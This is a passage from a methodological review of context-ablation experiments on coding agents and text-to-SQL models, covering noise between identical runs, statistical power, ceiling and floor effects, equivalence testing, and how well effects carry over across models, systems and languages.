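### Noise between identical runs

Some of the ten disagreements between outlines and nothing would probably have occurred even if the context hadn't changed. When Sam-Bodden reran the "nothing" condition with exactly the same prompts, the model solved 23 tasks instead of 25. It failed four that it had solved before and solved two that it had failed, so 6 of 70 outcomes changed. He had set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token and should in theory make its output repeatable.

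This noise also affected a follow-up test, in which he added a short list of the calls that the edited functions make. The model solved 26 tasks with the list and 23 in a new run without it, a gain of three tasks, but the gain over the original run was only one.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows that scores vary between identical runs for more than one model. The study tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature, running each ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, and a temperature of 0 did not reliably reduce it. Khoeurn and colleagues found similar variation in their database agent.

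A tiny difference between runs can grow because the agent reads its own earlier words. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 agreed for 93 tokens on a task from the web framework Django. The first run then proposed to search for a particular class, searched in a single file, and later put its new method in the wrong place. The second proposed to check the source code, searched a whole folder, and solved the task.

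We can use Sam-Bodden's rerun to estimate what a single run per condition can detect. In McNemar's test, the smallest effect that a study will detect 80% of the time is roughly

2.8 × √(number of tasks with different outcomes) / (number of tasks).

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. If noise alone changes 6 of 70 outcomes, the smallest detectable effect is 9.8 points. With the ten disagreements that Sam-Bodden observed between providing outlines and providing nothing, it is 12.6 points, so his description of the result as a "powered null" is too generous. If noise changes 6 in 70 outcomes, detecting a 5-point effect with one run per condition would take about 270 tasks, and a 2-point effect about 1,700.

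### More tasks or more repeats

A study's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Khatri estimated by simulation that his design, with 17 tasks and three repeats, would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. He estimates that detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

A simple formula gives much the same answer. Let Δ be the effect, p the pass rate, K the number of repeats per condition, and T the variance of the true effect from task to task. The number of tasks needed is about

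N = (2.8 / Δ)² × (T + 2p(1 − p) / K).

A study needs 131 tasks to detect a 10-point effect if the agent passes the tasks half the time, there are three repeats, and the effect is the same on every task. If the effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the study needs 162 tasks. Both numbers are within Khatri's range.

Under the formula, using ten repeats instead of three lowers the two figures to 39 and 71 tasks. Repeats also help in Khatri's simulation. For 17 tasks, going from three repeats to ten raises the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which is about the power that three repeats give for an effect twice as large. These figures contradict the statement he prints beside them, that adding repeats "barely helps". Averaging ten runs instead of three can shrink run-to-run noise by a factor of at most √(10/3), or about 1.8, so repeats in his simulation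 seem to help about as much as they could.

He says repeats help little because variation between tasks dominates. Tasks do differ greatly in difficulty, but this cancels when every condition uses the same tasks, leaving only differences in the size of the effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports a comparison of two closely related models on SWE-bench Verified in which variation between repeated runs of the same task added about six times as much noise as the choice of tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total noise to about a quarter. Repeats may help less in a context ablation, because a file can matter a great deal in one repository and not at all in another.

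Khatri's advice to add tasks is still sound when the number of attempts is fixed, because an attempt at a new task reduces both kinds of noise, while a repeat reduces only one. But suitable tasks can be hard to find. Only six of the roughly 40 repositories he surveyed met his criteria.

Repeated runs also can't show whether a result holds for other tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical noise level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement 36. These figures cover only run-to-run noise on the same 500 tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is an extreme case, with 52 runs of a single task for each pairing it tested, which can measure noise on that task very precisely.

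### Tasks that always pass or always fail

If an agent always passes or always fails a task, whatever the condition, that task can't show which condition is better. Researchers call this a ceiling effect when the task is too easy and a floor effect when it is too hard. McNemar's test leaves such tasks out.

Tasks that an agent nearly always passes, or nearly always fails, are almost as uninformative. If a file doubles the agent's odds of success, a 50% pass rate rises to 67%, but a 98% pass rate rises only to 99%, and a 2% pass rate only to about 4%. An experimenter could easily detect the first change but would need thousands of attempts to detect the others.

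Most of Khatri's tasks were too easy or too hard to show a difference between conditions. He had tried to avoid this by screening 84 candidate tasks with Codex and adding four that it passed only sometimes. On those four, Codex passed 7 of 12 attempts without a file and 5 of 12 in each of the other conditions. With 12 attempts per condition, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 40 percentage points, although Khatri presents this as a test with enough power to detect an effect.

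Uninformative tasks also pull the average effect towards zero. If a file raises the pass rate by 40 points on 3 tasks and does not change it on the other 12, the average gain is 8 points. That average is the right figure for an engineer whose real work resembles the 15 tasks, but it is misleading for anyone who wants to know whether the file can help at all.

The informative tasks also differ between agents. Across the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.75, so mostly the same tasks were hard for both. But 6 of the 15 had mixed results for only one agent. For example, Claude Code passed one task from the package manager pdm in 4 of 9 attempts, while Codex failed it every time. On another pdm task, Claude Code passed all 9 attempts and Codex passed 6. Tasks chosen well for one agent may therefore be uninformative for another.

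Nine attempts are not enough to classify a task reliably. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all nine attempts 39% of the time, and the task will then appear to be at the ceiling. Some of the six mismatches could therefore be due to chance.

Khatri suggests that such differences explain why earlier studies of instruction files reached conflicting results. He contrasts a study by Lulla and colleagues, in which Codex agents worked faster with the files, with one by Gloaguen and colleagues, which he describes as a study of Claude agents. But only one of the four models Gloaguen and colleagues tested was a Claude model. The results also conflict mainly on time and cost, which differences in the tasks an agent sometimes passes do not obviously explain. Khatri's advice to screen tasks separately for each agent is good even if his explanation is wrong.

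### What a null result rules out

A non-significant result doesn't show that an input has no effect, so an experimenter can use an equivalence test to show that any effect is small. The experimenter chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect. The conditions with and without the input count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

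*WitnessGym* (2026) used this method to test whether two judges could tell artificial bugs from real ones. To show that a judge did no better or worse than chance (50%), within the chosen margin, its whole interval had to lie between 45% and 55% accuracy, not merely include 50%. Both judges met this requirement on the main measure. On a secondary measure, one judge's interval reached 55.25%, so the paper does not claim equivalence there.

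The agent test by Adkins and Trapaidze does well by this standard. Allowing several snippets per file changed the score by −1.4 points, with a 90% interval from about −4.0 to +1.2. This interval excludes a gain as large as the 7.6 points found in the test without tools, and would satisfy a margin of 5 points. For Sam-Bodden's outlines, the interval runs from about −10.3 to +4.5, so his study can't rule out a gain that many engineers would want.

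Khatri reports that the differences between his conditions are below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex. He calls these bounds descriptive, not a powered claim of equivalence. They may also be too tight, because he calculated them by resampling his tasks, and tasks at the floor or ceiling contribute a difference of zero to every sample. When most tasks are like this, the interval will be narrow even if the file would matter a great deal for other tasks.

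These bounds are consistent with the gain of 2.4 points that Gloaguen and colleagues observed with developers' files. A p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. The studies make it unlikely that a typical instruction file raises success by 20 points on tasks like these. They don't show that such files are useless, and a file that states a fact missing from the repository could still matter a lot. An average near zero can also combine gains and losses, as it did for the database translator.

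### Changes in how the agent works

Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files barely changed agents' success rates, but agents that had one ran more tests and read more files. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, though part of that difference must reflect whether the project uses `uv` at all. GPT-5.2 also used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens when it had an instruction file. The files did not help agents reach the code that needed changing any sooner, even though most of the files written by models included an overview of the repository.

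By the definition of reliance, then, the agents relied on the files. In one ablation, for example, the team removed the testing instructions from the files that GPT-5.2 had generated, and GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 21% on the new tasks and by 16% on SWE-bench Lite. Both drops were significant, but success did not change significantly on either set of tasks.

Khatri found a possible effect of the same kind in opshin, a compiler whose instruction file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the on-demand version, which contained the same text for this project. The average attempt took 2,689 seconds without the file and between 2,030 and 2,070 with it. Codex took about the same time in every condition.

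The explanation makes sense, since an agent that knows a test suite is slow has good reason to run only the tests it needs, but the evidence is weak. Khatri noticed the pattern only after looking at the results, and the count of test runs covers four tasks, one of which went slightly the other way. Even if all four had agreed, his paired test could not have given a p-value below 0.125. If the saving is real, it is about ten minutes per attempt, which would easily justify a one-line warning in the file.

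## Do the results carry over to other models, tasks and languages?

In the notebook study, removing column names lowered accuracy much more than removing data values. Three parts of this result might carry over to another model, or to SQL instead of pandas: the size of each effect, its sign (whether the input helps or harms), and the ranking of the two inputs. One of these can carry over when another does not. In the translator study, for example, removing the translator on BigQuery hurt both models, but it hurt Qwen3.5-27B far more than Gemini.

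### Four model sizes and two benchmarks

In *CodeS*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) ran the same ablations on four models that write SQL, with 1, 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The four models had nearly the same training and received the same kind of prompt, so they allow an unusually clean comparison of sizes, though newer models have long since surpassed them.

Each prompt contained a question, three worked examples, and a list of the most relevant tables and columns. The list gave each column's data type and two sample values, and a comment if the name was unclear (such as `pim` for "penalty minutes"). It also marked the keys, the columns that identify rows and link tables. A search tool added any stored values that matched words in the question.

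The table shows how the score changed, in percentage points, when Li and colleagues removed one of these inputs. They used 1,034 questions from Spider and 1,534 from BIRD.

| Removed | 1B | 3B | 7B | 15B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spider** | | | | |
| Sample values | +0.2 | −1.4 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Comments | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Data types | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Keys | +0.2 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
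| Values matching the question | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| **BIRD** | | | | |
| Sample values | −1.5 | −1.8 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Comments | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Data types | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Keys | −2.2 | −2.9 | −3.5 | −3.0 |
| Values matching the question | −3.2 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Li and colleagues give no error bars, but if results with and without an input have a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8, the margin of error is roughly 1.5 to 2.4 points on BIRD and 1.8 to 3 points on Spider. No Spider difference in the table exceeds 1.8 points. On BIRD, sample values clearly affect the two largest models, and keys clearly affect all but the smallest. Comments and data types have no clear effect on any single model. All four models did slightly worse on BIRD without comments, which suggests that comments help slightly,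 but the models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate studies would be. It is unclear whether data types help or hurt.

The loss from removing sample values on BIRD grew with model size, from 1.5 to 3.2 points, or from 6% to 9% of the original score. This is weak evidence that larger models make more use of data values, because the increase of 1.7 points has a margin of error of at least 2 points, and the smallest model lost the most when the values that matched the question were removed.

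The ranking of the inputs was more consistent. On BIRD, keys and sample values were the two most important of the four kinds of column information at every size. On Spider, the order changed from one size to the next, as we would expect if most of the differences are noise.

Sample values probably matter more on BIRD because its databases are larger and messier, averaging about 549,000 rows, compared with 2,000 in Spider. A query that filters by gender has to use the stored form, such as "F", and a model can't always predict it. The two benchmarks also score queries differently. Spider runs each query on several versions of the database to catch answers that are right by luck, while BIRD uses only one. Moving from one benchmark to the other therefore changes the data, the names and the scoring at once.

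### One model in three systems

The software around a model can also change how much an input matters. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EGREFINE*, ran Qwen3.5-27B in three text-to-SQL systems. C3 prompts the model for the query directly, DIN-SQL breaks the task into steps, and a system modelled on MAC-SQL divides the work among several agents.

They tested two inputs. The first was the column names, which they compared with abbreviated versions, such as `cntry` for `country`, on 2,853 questions derived from Spider. The second was the hints supplied with BIRD questions to explain specialist knowledge. The table shows execution accuracy in percent.

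| | C3 | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, original names | 72.8 | 80.4 | 63.8 |
| Spider, abbreviated names | 70.9 | 76.7 | 59.6 |
| Loss from abbreviation | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| BIRD, no hints | 41.5 | 38.6 | 30.0 |
| BIRD, with hints | 54.2 | 62.1 | 46.7 |
| Gain from hints | 12.7 | 23.5 | 16.8 |

Abbreviated names lowered the score in all three systems, so the direction of the effect carried over. The losses differ by up to 2.3 points, which is about the margin of error for such a comparison. The true margin is probably wider, because many of the questions are variants of one another.

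The hints show more clearly that the size of an effect can depend on the system. With the same model and questions, they improved DIN-SQL's score by almost 11 points more than C3's, a difference far too large to be noise. They also changed which system was best.

*EGREFINE* mainly aims to find better column names. A language model suggests replacements for unclear names, and the program keeps a replacement only if it raises the average accuracy of C3 and DIN-SQL on the questions that need that column. On the abbreviated databases, the new names raised accuracy by 2.6 points for C3, 2.5 for DIN-SQL and 0.6 for MAC-SQL. Names chosen with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also helped a 9-billion-parameter one, raising its scores by 2.0 to 5.0 points, nearly as much as names chosen with the smaller model itself.

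On BIRD, where the program replaced only 28 of 798 names, renaming seems to help one system and hurt two others. On the 126 questions that use a renamed column, DIN-SQL gained 6.3 points (eight questions), while C3 lost 1.6 (two questions) and MAC-SQL lost 3.2 (four questions). Wang and colleagues attribute MAC-SQL's loss to its agents, which sometimes respond to a clearer name by rewriting the whole query and dropping a necessary part. They found examples of this on the abbreviated databases. But MAC-SQL gained about 19 questions on BIRD as a whole, so it must have gained about 23 on questions that use no renamed column. The new names might affect those questions indirectly, since they appear in the same prompt, but a shift that large makes it hard to attribute a loss of only four questions to the names.

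Wang and colleagues also tested C3 on 96 new BIRD questions that had not been used to choose the names. They report a gain of 1.04 points, which is five times the gain on the original questions but equals only one question out of 96.

### Column descriptions and what surrounds them

Three of these text-to-SQL studies tested written descriptions of columns, so we can compare the effect of one kind of input across very different settings. In *CodeS*, removing comments lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points on Spider and 1.1 on BIRD. In *EGREFINE*, adding a short description to each unclear column raised C3's accuracy on the abbreviated databases by 1.7 points, or by 1.2 points if the columns already had better names.

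The gains were much larger in the third study. In *Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues (2026) used data that Intel collects from computers around the world. They tested GPT-4.1 on 30 questions based on queries written by Intel's experts, and took the descriptions from the company's data dictionary. When the prompt contained only the tables each question needed, descriptions raised accuracy from 43.3% to 56.7%. With the ten tables that a search tool ranked as most relevant, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 63.3%. With all 25 tables, it rose from 36.7% by more than 26 percentage points.

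Nearly all the effects have the same sign, but their size ranges from less than 1 point to more than 26. This is probably partly because Spider's column names are mostly ordinary words, while Intel's include abbreviations and technical terms that an outsider couldn't interpret. The descriptions also came from different sources. The Intel gains are very imprecise, because 30 questions give a margin of error of about 18 points.

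Bouattour and colleagues also tested worked examples and a "validation" step, which checks each query against fixed rules and sends faulty ones back to the model. They ran every combination of the three additions. The table shows accuracy, in percent, when the prompt contained only the database tables needed for the query.

| Other additions | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 53.3 |
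| Validation | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Descriptions | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| Descriptions and validation | 66.7 | 90.0 |

With the examples added, the model solved three more questions when they were used alone, no more when they were combined with validation, and eight more when they were combined with descriptions. The gain of eight would be statistically significant unless adding the examples also made the model fail three or more questions that it had previously answered correctly. Bouattour and colleagues suggest that the model gets the structure of a query from the examples and the meaning of the columns from the descriptions, so each is more useful with the other.

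With the ten retrieved tables, examples alone no longer helped, and adding them to descriptions and validation slightly lowered the score. An engineer who had tested examples only with the correct tables would have expected a large gain. Examples may really have become harmful in this setting, perhaps because the prompt was longer or included irrelevant tables, but with so few questions the slight loss could also be chance.

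### How many notebook cells help

Two studies of notebooks seem to disagree about how much earlier code a model needs. In *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) found that results level off after about five to seven earlier cells (the blocks of text and code that make up a notebook). They cite Agashe and colleagues, who had previously put the number at around three.

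They attribute the difference to their notebooks, which include the instructions from earlier steps as extra cells and so have roughly twice as many cells. If every code cell comes with an instruction cell, six cells contain only three cells of code, and the two results agree. Counting lines or tokens would have made this easier to see.

The plateau may also reflect the limit on prompt length. Yin and colleagues cut their prompts to at most 900 tokens, so extra cells may often not have fitted. A current model can read a whole notebook, and its results could level off at quite a different number of cells.

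The amount of context needed also differed between tasks within the study. Yin and colleagues used 422 problems from public notebooks and 660 that data scientists wrote for datasets that had only recently appeared online. They counted a problem as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded (pass@30). With a single cell, which held only the instruction, their model solved 44% of the public problems and 17% of the new ones. It failed mostly because the prompt didn't include the notebook's variables. With three cells it solved 72% and 36%, which is 92% of its full-context score on the public problems but only 74% on the new ones.

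They also removed a description of the tables, which listed the column names with example values. The table shows the loss in percentage points.

| Problems | Loss in pass@5 | Loss in pass@30 |
|---|---|---|
| Public notebooks | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| New notebooks | 7.9 | 11.4 |

The description mattered about twice as much for new problems as for those from public notebooks by one score, and four times as much by the other. Extra attempts partly made up for a missing description on the public problems, but on the new ones they widened the gap between results with and without it. Yin and colleagues point out that the public problems were easier and that similar code may have been in the model's training data. Either could explain why removing the description did less harm on the public problems, so public notebooks, like SWE-bench, may understate how much an input matters in private work.

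### From Python to Java, and from one task to another

*ComplexCodeEval* (Feng, Chong and colleagues, 2024) compared the value of context in two programming languages. Nine open models, all now outdated, had to write functions taken from popular GitHub projects. The prompt began with the function's description and signature (its name, inputs and output), and the team then added more context in stages. The table shows average CodeBLEU scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

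| Prompt | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Description and signature | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Imported libraries added | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Rest of the file added | 30.6 | 41.2 |
| Functions that the code calls added | 33.1 | 49.9 |

The full context raised every model's score in both languages, by an average of 8.0 points in Python and 20.7 in Java. Adding the imported libraries gave the largest increase in Python, while adding the called functions gave the largest in Java. The effect of adding the called functions, which was the last step, also varied greatly between models. In Java, it raised CodeLlama-7B's score by 13.1 points but left CodeLlama-13B's almost unchanged.

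These results don't show that the language caused the difference, because the Python and Java functions came from different projects and did different things. There were also only 84 to 100 functions per language. A fairer test would use the same programs written in both languages. CodeBLEU measures similarity to the original code, so we can't tell how many more functions would have worked.

Feng and colleagues exaggerate how far context can lift a small model above a large one, because they compare scores from different languages. They cite CodeLlama-7B's 49.53 with full context and CodeLlama-34B's 27.54 without it, a gap of 22 points, but the first score is for Java and the second is for Python. Within each language, the small model with full context still scores higher than the large model without it, by 15.5 points in Java and 4.9 in Python.

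In a second task, the models had to complete a half-written function. Adding the description and the rest of the file raised the average BLEU score from 12.7 to 22.8 in Python and from 23.0 to 40.7 in Java. Java gained more in points (17.7 against 10.1), but Python gained slightly more in relative terms (80% against 77%). By edit similarity, Java gained more in relative terms as well. Which language benefits more from context therefore depends on the score used and on whether the gain is absolute or relative.

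The best kind of context can also differ between two tasks on the same code. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models Java methods, drawn from 51 projects, in which a program had replaced meaningful names with meaningless ones. In one task, the models had to detect which names the program had replaced. In the other, they received a list of those names and had to suggest the originals.

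There were six versions of the context:

- the method alone;
- an outline of the class around it;
- the whole class;
- the class with the methods that directly call this one or that it calls;
- passages that a search tool found in the repository, up to a limit of 8,000 tokens;
- up to two pieces of information that the model itself asked for, with at most 700 tokens in total.

Detection worked best when the model chose what to look up, with an F1 score of up to 91.56%. For suggesting names, the surrounding class generally helped. The highest share of exactly recovered names was 16.42%, when the context was the class and the directly connected methods. For the names of fields (the variables that belong to a class or object), the best result was 32.93%, with passages from the search tool. So no single context was best even for this narrow kind of work, but the best scores don't show how much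 the results differed between contexts for any one model.

Queyrut and colleagues also say that more context does not always help, citing the models' poorer recovery of names in longer methods. This is weaker evidence than an ablation, because longer methods also contain more names and more complicated code. To show that length itself does harm, an experimenter would have to add or remove code around the same names.

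### Why gains from different studies can't share a ranking

The following table collects the gains from five results in this section so that readers can compare how much each kind of context helps.

| Context added | Score used | Without | With | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, DIN-SQL on BIRD (Wang and colleagues) | Execution accuracy | 38.6 | 62.1 | 23.5 | 61% |
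| File and called functions, Java (Feng and colleagues) | CodeBLEU | 29.2 | 49.9 | 20.7 | 71% |
| Column descriptions, needed tables only (Bouattour and colleagues) | Execution accuracy | 43.3 | 56.7 | 13.3 | 31% |
| Table description, new notebooks (Yin and colleagues) | Pass@30 | 37.2 | 48.6 | 11.4 | 31% |
| Sample values, 15B model on BIRD (Li and colleagues) | Execution accuracy | 31.9 | 35.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

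Hints rank first by points gained, and the Java context ranks first by relative gain. Neither ranking means much, because 20 more correct queries in every 100 can't be compared with 20 points of textual similarity. Relative gains don't solve this problem, and they make an input look more valuable when the starting score is low. Going from 5% to 10% doubles the score but adds fewer solved tasks than going from 50% to 60%.

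Each input's rank also depends on which result we pick. The table description from the notebooks has a gain of 11.4, 7.9, 4.1 or 2.8 points, depending on the problems and the number of attempts. A gain of 2.8 would rank it below sample values. The gain from the hints would be 12.7 points instead of 23.5 if we used the result for C3.

The problem grows with the number of studies, and Wang, Duan and colleagues surveyed 146. Counting how often each kind of context helped would be safer than ranking the average gains, because it is easier to compare whether context helped than how much it helped. Even that count would probably be too favourable, since researchers who propose a new kind of context are more likely to publish when it works.

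### What has to match

To test whether an effect differs between two models, an experimenter should give both the same tasks, remaining context, replacement for the removed input, and number of attempts, and score them the same way. If the models run inside an agent, the agent's software and tools should match too. To compare two tasks or languages, the experimenter should use the same model and change only the task or language.

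The notebook study found that column names matter more than data values, but it tested DataCoder and GPT-3.5, so the ranking needs retesting before anyone applies it to current models. *EGREFINE* shows that Qwen3.5-27B still does worse with abbreviated names, but it didn't remove the names entirely or test the values separately, so it can't show which matters more. A current model could run on the same 1,654 notebook tasks, once with the full tables, once without the column names, and once without the data values. The ranking may well change for an agent that can open the data file.

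Comparing two drops takes more tasks than detecting one. The difference between them contains the noise of both, so if that noise is independent and equally large, detecting a difference takes twice as many tasks as detecting a single drop of the same size. The difference is also usually smaller than either drop. Showing that one model's drop is only half as large as another's takes about eight times as many tasks as detecting the larger drop.

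The tasks must also be of suitable difficulty for both models. This is hard to arrange because, as Khatri found, the tasks that an agent solves only some of the time differ from one agent to another. Wang and colleagues had this problem with a benchmark of large company databases, on which C3 and DIN-SQL each solved 7 of 88 questions. Better column names changed neither score, but both scores were so low (a floor effect) that this is weak evidence about whether names matter in such databases.
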